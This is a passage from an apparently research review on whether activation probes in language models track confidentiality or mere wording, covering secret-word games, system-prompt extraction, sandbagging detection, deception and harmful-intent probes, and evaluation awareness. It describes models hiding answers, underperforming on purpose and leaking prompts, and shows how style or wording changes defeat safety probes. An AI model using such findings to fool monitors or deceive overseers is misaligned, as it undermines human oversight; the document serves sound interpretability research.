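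Probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to output it. When the team built models that hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. Nobody had told this oracle to keep "leaf" secret. It had presumably learned to ignore a signal that was always present. It represented the word but didn't output it when asked, and nothing suggests that it represented the word as a secret.

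The Taboo studies have the same gap. They compare a model that has a secret with one that doesn't, so the models differ in content as well as secrecy. To find out whether a model marks content as secret, researchers would have to keep the content the same and change only whether it is secret. For example, one copy could describe the moon while hiding the word "moon", and another could give the same description in a game that allows the word. The logit lens should find "moon" in both. Any mark of secrecy would have to be among the differences between the two copies, and it should also appear with other hidden words.

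### Recognising the answer that a model hides

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrowed a method from criminal investigation. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and checks whether the suspect responds more strongly to it. Dingeto's Probe of Internal Recognition does this with multiple-choice questions. It starts from questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and computes

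**w** = average of (**x**_correct − mean of **x**_wrong)

where each **x** is the activation at the last token of an answer option, and the outer average runs over the questions. On a new question, the option that lies furthest along **w** is the one that the model supposedly recognises as correct.

In one test, eight models were prompted to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The probe still picked the correct option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models couldn't answer, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, and guessing would give 0.25. The result also held when Dingeto trained models to underperform on purpose.

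The controls here are better than in most of the work on privacy. When a question has only two options, a probe can find the right answer by detecting the false one the model is about to give and choosing the other. Such a probe scored 0.985, but fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on false ones. The recognition probe passed that test. On one model that had learned to underperform, it scored 0.82, while a method that used only the text of the options scored 0.30. Adding **w** at a wrong option made Gemma-2-9b choose that option 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions, so the model seems to make some use of this direction when it picks an answer.

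So the probe probably tracks which answer the model takes to be correct. But Dingeto built it from honest answers, so nothing in it marks an answer as hidden. To detect concealment, the method needs a further step, which compares the recognised answer with the one the model gave:

*D* = highest score − score of the given answer

A large *D* means that the model recognised one option and chose another. Using *D* to tell hidden answers from unknown ones gave an AUROC of 0.718 on a model that Dingeto had trained and 0.892 on one from another team. These results are useful for auditing models, but the researcher calculates the mismatch between recognition and choice, and the model might have no internal state that corresponds to it.

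### What an order to hide does

If a model represented the duty to hide something, telling it to keep a secret should do more than make it avoid certain words. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to choose the one that went with a given word.

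For Claude Opus 4.6, it chose correctly 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a story whose secret was "lighthouse", an old man climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

A stronger instruction told the model to write about something completely unrelated and avoid every association with the word. The reader then guessed correctly only 25.0 percent of the time for Opus 4.6, well below chance. A story that avoids anything to do with violins looks less like a violin story than one that avoids something else, so the reader tends to pick the wrong one. Reversing the reader's choices would give the right answer 75 percent of the time, so the stories still reveal nearly as much as before.

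Under the stronger order, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse for secret words as unrelated as "violin" and "copper". When the secret word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

The order clearly affects the writing, but the stronger version is also an instruction about the topic. A model can obey it as it would "write about anything except boats", using only the word and the command to avoid it. The weaker order allows a cleaner comparison because Holtzman and West also tested models that received the word with no mention of secrecy. For Opus 4.6, 78 percent of guesses were correct with or without the weaker order. For Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Sonnet 4.6, it lowered correct guesses by 20 to 27 percentage points from near 100 percent.

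Holtzman and West also report that the secret word never appeared in any story under any condition. Taken literally, this includes stories from models that were not told to hide it, so its absence is poor evidence that the instruction kept it out.

The experiment measured only text, so it doesn't show how a model encodes the order. The results would fit a model that marks the word internally as secret, but they would fit equally well a model that has a conspicuous word in its prompt and an instruction that pushes the story toward or away from it. Holtzman and West suspect that attention is responsible, since a model has to attend to a word to avoid it. They support this with a test in which they told models to focus on a decoy word instead. For Llama 4, correct guesses of the real secret fell to 51 percent, while the decoy showed through in 71 percent of cases.

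Good results from a small model can also be misleading. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters leaked nothing detectable about their secret words, while 84 percent of guesses about the 70-billion-parameter version's word were correct. The small models had the same instructions, so they were probably not better at keeping secrets and may just be worse at carrying a theme through a story.

The secret word in these stories also differs from a confidence because, like the secret word in Taboo, it must be kept from everyone. By contrast, Tom can discuss the ring with Sam as much as he likes and only has to keep it secret from Ana. A model that avoided the secret word with everyone would do as well as one that kept track of who may hear it.

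### Predicting a disclosure before it starts

Companies that deploy a model usually give it a system prompt, instructions that users don't see, and some users try to make the model reveal it. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked in *I've Decided to Leak* whether a model's activations show, before it writes anything, that it will reveal the prompt.

They combined 212 system prompts with 44 requests designed to extract them. Each model answered every combination once with its most likely reply and 16 times with random sampling. If any of the 17 replies gave away the system prompt's main contents, even in translation, they counted the combination as a leak. They then trained a logistic probe to predict leaks from activations at the last prompt token.

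The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.96 on three open models, including Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether it generalised, Dong and colleagues kept 42 system prompts and 8 requests out of the training data. When both the system prompt and the request were new, the probe's AUROC was still 0.90 to 0.94. This test is stricter than a random split, and the result shows that the probe had not just memorised particular requests.

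The labels suggest that a model's activations at the end of a prompt can contain a raised risk of disclosure, but hardly the settled decision that the title describes. Those activations are the same for all 17 replies to a given prompt, which differ only because of how the next tokens are chosen at random. For Qwen-2.5-7B, random sampling turned up 1,657 more leaks than the most likely replies did, which is over a third of all its leaking combinations. In such cases the model can disclose the prompt in one reply and withhold it in the next, from the same starting state.

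The wording of the request is an obvious cue to this risk. Suppose that half of the requests succeed 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent. A rule based only on which half a request belongs to would have an AUROC of 0.90, by the same arithmetic as the commercial-use rule for ConfAIde. These success rates are invented, but real requests surely differ in how well they work. New requests would test such a rule properly only if they had little in common with the old ones, and eight is a small sample. Dong and colleagues also tried probes with random weights, which scored close to 0.5. This shows that training matters, but not what the trained probe uses. Testing a classifier given only the text of the request would be more informative. So would scoring the probe separately for each request, across all the system prompts, because the wording of the request would then be the same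 in every comparison.

A second test mixed ordinary questions with attempts to obtain the system prompt in translated or encoded form. The probe had an F1 score of 0.90, and a language model that read the finished replies had a score of 0.86. The F1 score combines the share of leaks that a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

However, 3,392 of the 4,876 test cases were ordinary questions, and the other 1,484 were attempts. In total, 1,026 cases led to a leak. If none of those were ordinary questions, a rule that flagged every attempt would catch every leak, and 69 percent of its flags would be correct, giving an F1 score of 0.82. The probe beats this by a fair margin, so it apparently does more than recognise attempts, though recognising them could still account for much of its score.

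The probe is also weak evidence about whether models represent a duty of confidentiality, because most of these system prompts weren't secret. They came from a popular public collection of prompts for tasks such as translation and programming. A model that repeats one of them is complying with a request to repeat text, and the probe might respond the same way to a request to repeat a poem. Researchers could check this by giving the model permission, in half of the system prompts, to share them. If the probe detects an intention to disclose, it should respond in both halves whenever the model is about to comply, but if it detects breaches of confidence, it should respond only where the model has no permission.

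## Probes that turned out to read wording: controlled tests on other concepts

Hardly anyone has tested whether privacy probes still work when the wording or format changes. Researchers have run such tests on probes for other concepts, including harmful intent, deception and a model's awareness that it is being tested. They usually start with a probe that scores almost perfectly, then run it again on prompts that express the same concept in different words or a different layout, or a different concept in the same words.

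### Harmful requests with the harm removed

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that flag malicious requests. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions, using the last token's activations in the final layer. Accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out prompts from the same collections. Even a probe on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, reached 94 to 98 percent.

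Wang, Wei and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up how typical each word or short phrase is of each kind of prompt. It did nearly as well as the probes, with an accuracy of 84 to 100 percent overall and above 95 percent for most pairs of collections. The contextual-integrity study has no such word-count baseline. The result shows that words alone would have been enough for the task, but not that the probes relied on them.

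To find out what the probes relied on, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt and keep the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe for harm should let these prompts through, but the probes flagged most of them. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless prompts so that they no longer sounded like the originals, and the probes let most of them through. These are the accuracies for AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests:

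| Model | Original prompts | Harmful words replaced | Replaced and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Across all the models and collections, replacing the harmful words lowered the probes' accuracy by 63 to 91 percentage points. The probes also misclassified as harmful 40 to 80 percent of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

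The meaning of the middle column depends on which answer counts as correct, and the paper is inconsistent about this. At one point, Wang, Wei and colleagues write that a probe that understood harm should do worse on the rewritten prompts. That would be true if "malicious" were still the correct answer, but then 24.4 percent would be a good result, because the probe would have labeled most of the now-harmless prompts "benign". Their discussion of the paraphrases treats "benign" as correct, which is the only reading that fits the recovery in the last column.

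Even so, accuracy can understate how well a probe detects harm. Suppose a probe scores the bomb prompt 10 and the bread prompt 6, and flags everything above 3. It wrongly flags the bread prompt, but it ranks the two correctly. The cut-off came from comparing harmful requests with general instructions, which differ in many ways, so it could easily be wrong for two prompts that differ in one word. An AUROC for the original prompts against their harmless versions would show whether the probes respond to harm at all.

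Wang, Wei and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a prompt was safe, and the models were right 96.5 to 100 percent of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to detect this. They are probably right, but the scores they report are for ordinary collections such as AdvBench, where counting words also works well. Asking the models about the bread prompts would be a fairer comparison.

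### What a score near zero means

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious intent. Removing the most predictive words took the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models. At that level, the probe ranked more than nine out of ten pairs backwards, so the activations still separated the two groups very well. If the activations no longer contained anything about intent, the AUROC would be about 0.5.

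Suppose, for example, that harmless prompts score 0. In malicious prompts, the cue words add 12 and everything else adds −2, so they score 10 and the probe ranks every pair correctly. Without the cue words, the malicious prompts score −2 and the probe ranks every pair wrongly. The −2 could come from any minor difference that didn't affect the ranking while the cue words were there. It could also come from the deletions themselves if the researchers removed more words from the malicious prompts than from the harmless ones, because the gaps would then distinguish the two groups.

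The drop is therefore good evidence that the probes relied on cue words, but it doesn't show whether the models represent intent. *The Illusion of Intent* also compares harmless and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary, a test that requires no deletions. Standard probes had trouble telling these prompts apart too. Probes trained on such pairs did substantially better in a small pilot study.

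Sometimes whole passages reveal the answer to a probe. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). For example, a system prompt may order the model to underperform, or the model may mention the plan in its reasoning. Filtering out such text lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. When the researchers trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it, the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

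A score of 0.51, unlike one below 0.10, means that the probe had almost no signal to use. Part of the drop may come from using different models, but the result is a clear warning for secrecy research, where a probe can get the answer from words like "keep this secret" in the prompt.

### When the format or the source gives the answer

Layout can do the same job as a cue word. Researchers who look for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that somebody is testing it, often train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages. But benchmark questions also look different, since many of them are multiple-choice. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by crossing context with format on Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns give the share of prompts that each probe called a test:

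| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from standard benchmarks | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' chat messages | Use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe, trained only on the first and third kinds, responded almost entirely to format. It was right 51 percent of the time, averaged over the four rows. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template, not the style of the language.

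Training on all four kinds appears to solve the problem, but the test prompts came from the same four sets as the training prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the result as recovering "a genuine context signal", which may overstate it. All the deployment prompts started as messages in one collection of chats, so the second probe could have learned to recognise the topics in that collection. The perfect score on the dialogue lines is also suspicious. The opening line of a conversation contains little evidence that the model is being tested, and Devbunova calls these lines only a proxy. A probe that gets all of them right has more likely learned where they come from. Testing it on prompts from new sources would show whether it detects the context or the source.

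Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, found the same problem with types of reasoning. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation). A probe on Qwen3-14B's activations identified the type with 100 percent accuracy. The team then used a regression to predict each activation vector from the question's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions from the activations and trained a probe on the remainder. It was about 33.5 percent accurate, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

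Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation came entirely from format. But their control would have produced this result whatever the model represented. Leaving aside the options and the length, the regression subtracts from each activation vector the average for its source:

**r**ᵢ = **h**ᵢ − **m**ₛ

where **m**ₛ is the average activation over all questions from source *s*. The remainders **r** therefore average zero for every source. Since each source supplies exactly one type of reasoning, they also average zero for every type. A logistic probe learns from differences between these averages, and when there are none, the weights that fit best are all zero. The probe would drop to chance even if the model represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. (The regression that Sahoo and colleagues used also shrinks its predictions slightly, so the averages are only close to zero.)

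The paper acknowledges that the control may remove genuine signal. No analysis of these 750 questions could separate the type of reasoning from the source, so neither the score of 100 percent nor the score of 33.5 percent is good evidence about whether the model represents types of reasoning.

Their steering test includes the random-vector control that the privacy studies lack. Steering toward a different type of reasoning corrected 40.0 percent of previously wrong answers. Twenty random directions of the same length corrected 31.7 percent on average, and 5 of them did at least as well as the reasoning direction. The test had at most 15 questions, though, so it could have missed a modest real effect.

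Some probes still work when researchers control for words. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) examines eight operations that models carry out while reasoning, such as arithmetic. A classifier given only the text can identify the operation fairly well. But the same token has different activations in different operations, and five of the eight operations still had a clear effect when the researchers matched the vocabulary. Those five also stayed above chance when the researchers controlled for words typical of a competing operation, although arithmetic did so only narrowly.

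### Same meaning or same words?

All of these studies test one probe at a time. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured how strongly wording shapes a model's activations in general. Their test uses three sentences: an anchor, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that shares most of the anchor's words but means something else. A version about confidentiality might look like this:

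- Anchor: "The doctor told the guests about Alex's illness without asking Alex."
- Paraphrase: "Alex never agreed to it, but the physician described the condition over dinner."
- Distractor: "The doctor told the guests about Alex's illness after asking Alex."

The team rescaled each sentence's vector to length 1 and measured the distances between the three. The model passes at a given layer if the anchor and the paraphrase are the closest pair:

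dist(*a*, *p*) < min(dist(*a*, *x*), dist(*p*, *x*))

where *a* is the anchor, *p* the paraphrase and *x* the distractor. The success rate is the share of triplets that pass. If the three distances were in random order, it would be one third.

Rizwan and colleagues ran the test on versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with two sets of sentences. The distractors in one set mostly swap a name or another entity, while those in the other also change attributes, such as colour, and relations, such as who does what to whom. Errors caused by shared words became less common in the later layers but never disappeared. Training the models to follow instructions made little difference in the first half of the layers and helped more in the second.

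The results also depended on how the team turned a sentence into one vector. Averaging over all tokens generally worked better than reading the last token, clearly on the entity swaps and less so on the other set. With averaging, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered, while with the last token it stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers. Last-token results also changed more when the team varied the prompt. That could weaken the evidence from the contextual-integrity probes, which read the last token, although the question in their template may help the model gather the relevant facts there.

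Rizwan and colleagues tested whether a model replaces words with meaning as its layers get deeper. They trained probes to identify the input token from its activation, which was easiest in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. But the middle layers were not better at capturing meaning, and on several standard tasks they did worse than the layers before and after them. So a layer where the exact words are hard to recover does not necessarily represent the situation.

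The team also tested embedding models, which developers train to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. These were almost perfect on the entity swaps but still did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed. This weakness matters for confidentiality, which depends heavily on relations. "Nancy told Bob about Steve" and "Steve told Bob about Nancy" contain the same words, but a different person's privacy is at stake in each.

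A model can fail the triplet test and still contain a usable direction for confidentiality, because the test measures distance along every axis at once. Suppose, ignoring the rescaling, that the paraphrase differs from the anchor by 4 units of wording and 0 units of duty, while the distractor differs by 1 unit of each. Their distances from the anchor are 4 and about 1.4, so the distractor is closer and the model fails. On the duty axis alone, the distances are 0 and 1, so the paraphrase is closer, as it should be. The test measures how much wording dominates the whole vector. To judge a particular probe, a researcher could run the same test using differences in the probe's score instead of distances between vectors.

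### When the probe fails but the concept is there

A defender of probing can attribute a probe's failure to its training data rather than to the model. If every training prompt has the same style, training doesn't teach the probe to ignore that style, and the probe may fail when the style changes even though the model represents the concept.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) supports this reply with an experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models. Kumar used system prompts to instruct the models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Probes that read the last token of the answer separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998. A classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.48 to 0.56, so vocabulary does not easily explain the result.

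Kumar then told the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate, childlike or sarcastic. Although the probes had beaten a word-count baseline, their average AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the 27-billion-parameter model. After Kumar trained new probes on neutral answers plus four of the styles, their average AUROC on the other four styles was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one.

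The improvement from 0.485 to 0.983 looks like a complete vindication of varied training data, and Kumar attributes the earlier collapse entirely to narrow data. But the second experiment on the larger model also used a different layer. Kumar's figures for the four unseen styles make it possible to separate the two changes:

| Training data | Layer | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
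| Neutral answers only | 27 | 0.485 |
| Neutral answers only | 34 | 0.921 |
| Neutral answers and four other styles | 34 | 0.983 |

Almost nine tenths of the improvement came with the change of layer. Varied training data helped, but the narrowly trained probe was already doing well at layer 34. This still supports the defender's main point, since the model contained the information and a probe at layer 27 missed it. A probe's failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the others.

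It is less certain that the recovered signal is deception. In 29 to 41 percent of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions. The probes scored these cases as highly as real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 for both. Kumar concludes that the probes detect that a model is working under a deceptive prompt, and that varied training may only have made this detection more robust. The 27-billion-parameter model's probe also scored 0.147 on a dataset where models contradict their own beliefs, which means it ranked most pairs backwards.

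*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) likewise finds that the system prompt used in training affects a deception probe's performance more than the dataset, the token or the layer. Varied training can therefore make a probe robust without making it detect the intended concept. A secrecy probe, for example, could detect the instruction "keep this secret" in any style, even when the model ignores it and reveals the secret.

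### What carries over to privacy

In the contextual-integrity study, every scenario has the same template and each pair shares a topic, so proper and improper flows cannot be separated by layout and source, the cues that separated tests from chats. Cue words such as "dinner party" are a more serious risk. Zhang and colleagues built their direction from unmatched texts, so it is more exposed to all of these failures.

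The size of these drops can't be used to predict how much a privacy probe's score would fall. Requests for bombs and malware have a distinctive vocabulary, and without it they lose most of what makes them recognisable. Many breaches of confidence, like the doctor's, use ordinary words, so a privacy probe may have had fewer obvious cues to learn from. But privacy often depends on a change of recipient or consent, and even specialised models had trouble with changes in relations in the triplet test.

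The evidence for the privacy probes also includes an AUROC of 0.84 on ConfAIde, a set of scenarios written by other researchers. The harmful-intent probes did badly on unfamiliar collections. In the worst case, a probe on Gemma-3-27b flagged none of the harmful prompts in a new collection and wrongly flagged 10.2 percent of a new set of harmless ones. These results are hard to compare, however, because Wang, Wei and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off and Wang, Xiong and Shu measured ranking. The Gemma probe must have ranked the wrongly flagged 10.2 percent above every harmful prompt, but it could have ranked all the other harmless prompts below them. Its AUROC could therefore be anything from 0 to about 0.90, so it may not have done worse than the privacy probe.

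## Tests that would separate meaning from wording

The results so far leave open whether a privacy direction tracks the duty of confidentiality. To settle the question, researchers need prompts in which the duty is present without its usual signs, or the reverse. They also need to decide beforehand what would count as success.

### What would count as a semantic representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on philosophy to propose three criteria for when a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property. The first criterion holds if a probe can predict the property from the activations on inputs it has not seen. To test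 the second, a researcher reduces the information, leaves the activations otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the model's output gets worse. The third helps explain mistakes, such as when a model refuses to explain "the secret of good bread", perhaps because it has wrongly represented a recipe as confidential.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, adds that the information should enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that persists when circumstances change slightly. Consistent failure can count as robust behaviour. Somebody who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round gets lost every time, and the map helps to explain why. A model playing a malicious gossip might likewise take each piece of news to exactly the person who mustn't hear it. Its disclosure rate would be terrible, but it could hardly pick the wrong person so reliably without representing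 the duty of confidentiality.

Yetman also points out that the map carries information about the ink available at the printer's. It doesn't represent the ink, because the ink plays no part in finding the way. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several sciences use the concept of representation, similarly argues that easily decodable information in a brain may not be a representation if no other part of the system receives it.

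For confidentiality, these ideas suggest four requirements:

1. The state carries information about whether a duty exists.
2. It survives changes of wording.
3. It follows the situation when the words point the other way.
4. The model uses it to decide what to write.

The third requirement is needed because the philosophers' criteria cannot choose between two properties that always occur together. Let *W* stand for secrecy wording and *C* for a duty of confidentiality, and suppose that every prompt has both or neither. The activations **h** then carry the same information about each:

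*I*(**h**; *W*) = *I*(**h**; *C*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. On such prompts, any test of information or use gives the same result for the wording and the duty. If the wording appears in half of the prompts with a duty and half of those without one, *W* carries no information about *C*, and neither would a state that depended only on the wording.

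### Crossing wording with duty

A crossed design achieves this balance by including all four combinations, as Devbunova did with context and format. In this example, each sentence follows "Tom is now having lunch with Ana."

| | Duty | No duty |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy wording | At the Secret Garden café, Sam told Tom about the ring he will give Ana next week. | At the Secret Garden café, Sam told Tom about the ring he gave Ana last week. |
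| No secrecy wording | At the Corner café, Sam told Tom about the ring he will give Ana next week. | At the Corner café, Sam told Tom about the ring he gave Ana last week. |

The café's name has no bearing on the ring, but it may be too weak a test, since a direction could activate on talk of secrecy and not on a name on a sign. Other prompts should therefore use "secret" in its ordinary sense, as in "Sam's plan was a secret until Ana said yes last week."

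These four sentences are also flawed, because the future tense always appears with the duty. A good set would include prompts that break this link, such as "the ring he bought last week for Ana's birthday tomorrow", which creates a duty, and "the ring that he and Ana will collect next week", which doesn't. People should also label the sentences without seeing the intended answers, and the researcher should drop any sentence they disagree on.

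The researcher then scores every prompt along the direction and averages within each of the four kinds. The effect of the wording is the average difference that it makes with and without a duty:

wording effect = ½ [(both − duty only) + (word only − neither)]

duty effect = ½ [(both − word only) + (duty only − neither)]

These are invented mean scores for two directions:

| | Both | Word only | Duty only | Neither | Wording effect | Duty effect |
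|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Direction B | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

For direction A, the wording adds 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4 when there is a duty and 2.6 − 0.2 = 2.4 when there isn't. The duty adds only 0.4 in either case. Direction B has the opposite pattern.

An ordinary set of pairs contains only "both" and "neither". Their scores differ by 2.8 on direction A and 2.7 on direction B, which is too similar to distinguish the two directions. The AUROCs are also similar. If the scores within each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC for separating "both" from "neither" is 0.98 for direction A and 0.97 for direction B. The directions differ clearly on the other two kinds. For ranking "duty only" above "word only", direction A has an AUROC of 0.08 and direction B has an AUROC of 0.95.

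Statistical significance would be a poor guide here. With 100 prompts of each kind and the same spread, the standard error of each effect is 0.1. Direction A's duty effect of 0.4 is four standard errors from zero, so a paper could truthfully report a highly significant effect of duty even though it is only a sixth the size of the wording effect.

Averages can also hide how wording and duty combine. Suppose a third direction scores 3.0 for "both", 0.3 for "word only", 0.4 for "duty only" and 0.2 for "neither". It responds strongly only when the duty and the wording occur together, perhaps because it detects explicit and genuine requests for secrecy. Yet its wording effect is 1.35 and its duty effect is 1.45, which looks like an even mixture of the two. Researchers should therefore publish all four scores as well as the two effects.

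The same method works for topic and general disapproval. Four factors give sixteen kinds of prompt, and the researcher can estimate each factor's effect by comparing the eight kinds that have it with the eight that don't. Some combinations are hard to write, such as a flagrant breach of confidence that nobody would disapprove of. Disapproval is easier to separate from a duty that nobody has broken yet.

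### Many phrasings, not just many examples

The results of a crossed design can still depend on the phrases the researcher chose. Noël (2026) shows how much this matters in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, a study of probes for evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then paired every test phrasing with every ordinary-use phrasing around identical task texts. This gave 36 directions for the same concept in each of ten small models.

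Two directions computed from the same pair of phrasings, on separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of phrasings had an average cosine of only 0.37. A single task text was enough to reproduce a phrasing's direction almost exactly. A direction can therefore look stable across task texts and still depend largely on the wording used to compute it.

The choice of phrasing also changed the conclusions. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between probe score and model size was +0.94 with one description of ordinary use and −0.82 with another, even though the test announcement was the same. Noël estimated how reliably such scores could rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.018 with one pair of phrasings. Unlimited task texts would have raised it only to 0.021, while unlimited phrasings would have raised it to 0.541.

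Someone who builds a secrecy direction from 500 versions of "keep this secret" and "share this" has tested only one contrast in phrasing. It would be better to use six ways of creating a duty and six ways of lifting it, then look for what the 36 resulting directions have in common. In Noël's study, about 27 percent of the variance in the directions was common to all the phrasings. Noël deliberately varied the 36 combinations, so the study's exact figures need not apply to secrecy. A shared part would be the best candidate for meaning, although it could also reflect general refusal.

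### The role-swap test

A different kind of prompt makes single words useless. Nora knows some news, and there are two possible rules about it:

| Rule | Bob asks Nora | Ivan asks Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Nora may tell Bob but not Ivan. | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Nora may tell Ivan but not Bob. | Forbidden | Permitted |

The two rules contain the same words. Bob and Ivan each ask in one permitted case and one forbidden case. Permission depends on whether the person asking matches the rule, so neither the rule nor the person alone is enough to determine it.

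This defeats any score that adds up separate contributions. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the contributions of the two rules, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ those of Bob and Ivan. The permitted cases score *g*₁ + *k*₁ and *g*₂ + *k*₂, and the forbidden ones *g*₁ + *k*₂ and *g*₂ + *k*₁. Both pairs have the same total:

(*g*₁ + *k*₁) + (*g*₂ + *k*₂) = (*g*₁ + *k*₂) + (*g*₂ + *k*₁)

If both permitted cases scored above some cut-off and both forbidden ones below it, the left side would have to be larger than the right, which is impossible. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the four numbers are. The four comparisons between a permitted and a forbidden case have differences of *k*₁ − *k*₂, *k*₂ − *k*₁, *g*₁ − *g*₂ and *g*₂ − *g*₁, so every correct comparison is offset by an incorrect one of the same size.

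If a linear probe on the activations scores well above chance (0.5), the model must already have combined the rule with the person asking. The probe can't do this itself, because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations. The researcher should test the probe on names that weren't in its training data, since a probe with thousands of weights might memorise particular combinations.

Contextual integrity calls for this kind of test because its norms apply to whole flows of information. A journalist isn't always an improper recipient, and consent that names one person doesn't permit disclosure to everyone. Wang and colleagues similarly explain that one recipient may properly receive information that another may not, depending on the transmission principle. But a model could pass their selectivity test by representing the recipient and the terms separately, without ever combining them.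 If it combined them in a later layer, it could pass the role-swap test too.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that ordinary probes find concepts such as "cat", but that finding a proposition such as "the cat sat on the mat" takes more. It describes a method that recovers lists of propositions, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), from activations. A privacy researcher would look for propositions such as MayTell(Nora, Bob), meaning that Nora may tell Bob.

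The order of the names can spoil the test. If the rule always ends with "but not Ivan" and the next sentence is "Ivan asks", a name that occurs twice in a row always marks a forbidden request. Half of the rules should put the ban first, as in "Nora may not tell Ivan but may tell Bob", and other sentences should separate the rule from the question. Holtzman and West similarly showed every pair of stories in both orders, because several of their models strongly favoured one position.

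A model could still pass this test by matching names, without any idea of confidentiality. "Nora may lend her car to Bob but not Ivan" has the same structure, so it is a useful control. A direction that works equally well on the car version probably represents permission in general.

The researcher can also leave the rule unstated. In one version, Sam will propose to Ana and Eve is helping him plan it. In the other, he will propose to Eve and Ana is helping. Tom then has lunch with Ana or with Eve. As before, whether Tom can mention the ring depends on both the version and his lunch companion, but now the model has to infer the duty of secrecy from what people know about proposals.

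### Sentences in which the words mislead

Shorter tests can check particular ways in which words and duties part company. The table shows how each of the four hypotheses would score one example, again with medicine as the topic:

| Test | Sentence | Wording | Topic | Disapproval | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Mia's diagnosis is not confidential, as she announced it on the radio. | High | High | Low | Low |
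| Expired duty | The merger was a secret until March, when both firms announced it. | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Another sense | Ben left the army for a job in the private sector. | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Another language | *Das Geheimnis guten Brots ist Zeit.* (German: "The secret of good bread is time.") | Depends | Low | Low | Low |
| Unfamiliar norm | In Oru, only farmers may hear how much rain fell. A baker asks Ola, who measured it. | Low | Low | Low | High |

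A direction that gave every sentence a low score would match the duty hypothesis's predictions in the first four rows. Each sentence therefore needs a partner in which the duty changes. In the partner sentences, Mia's diagnosis could be known only to her doctor, the merger could still be a month away, and a farmer could ask Ola about the rain.

The German sentence distinguishes two versions of the wording hypothesis. A direction tied to the English word "secret" should give it a low score, while one tied to the word's meaning should give it a high score. Translation therefore separates spelling from word meaning, but separating word meaning from duty requires the ring or the role swap in German.

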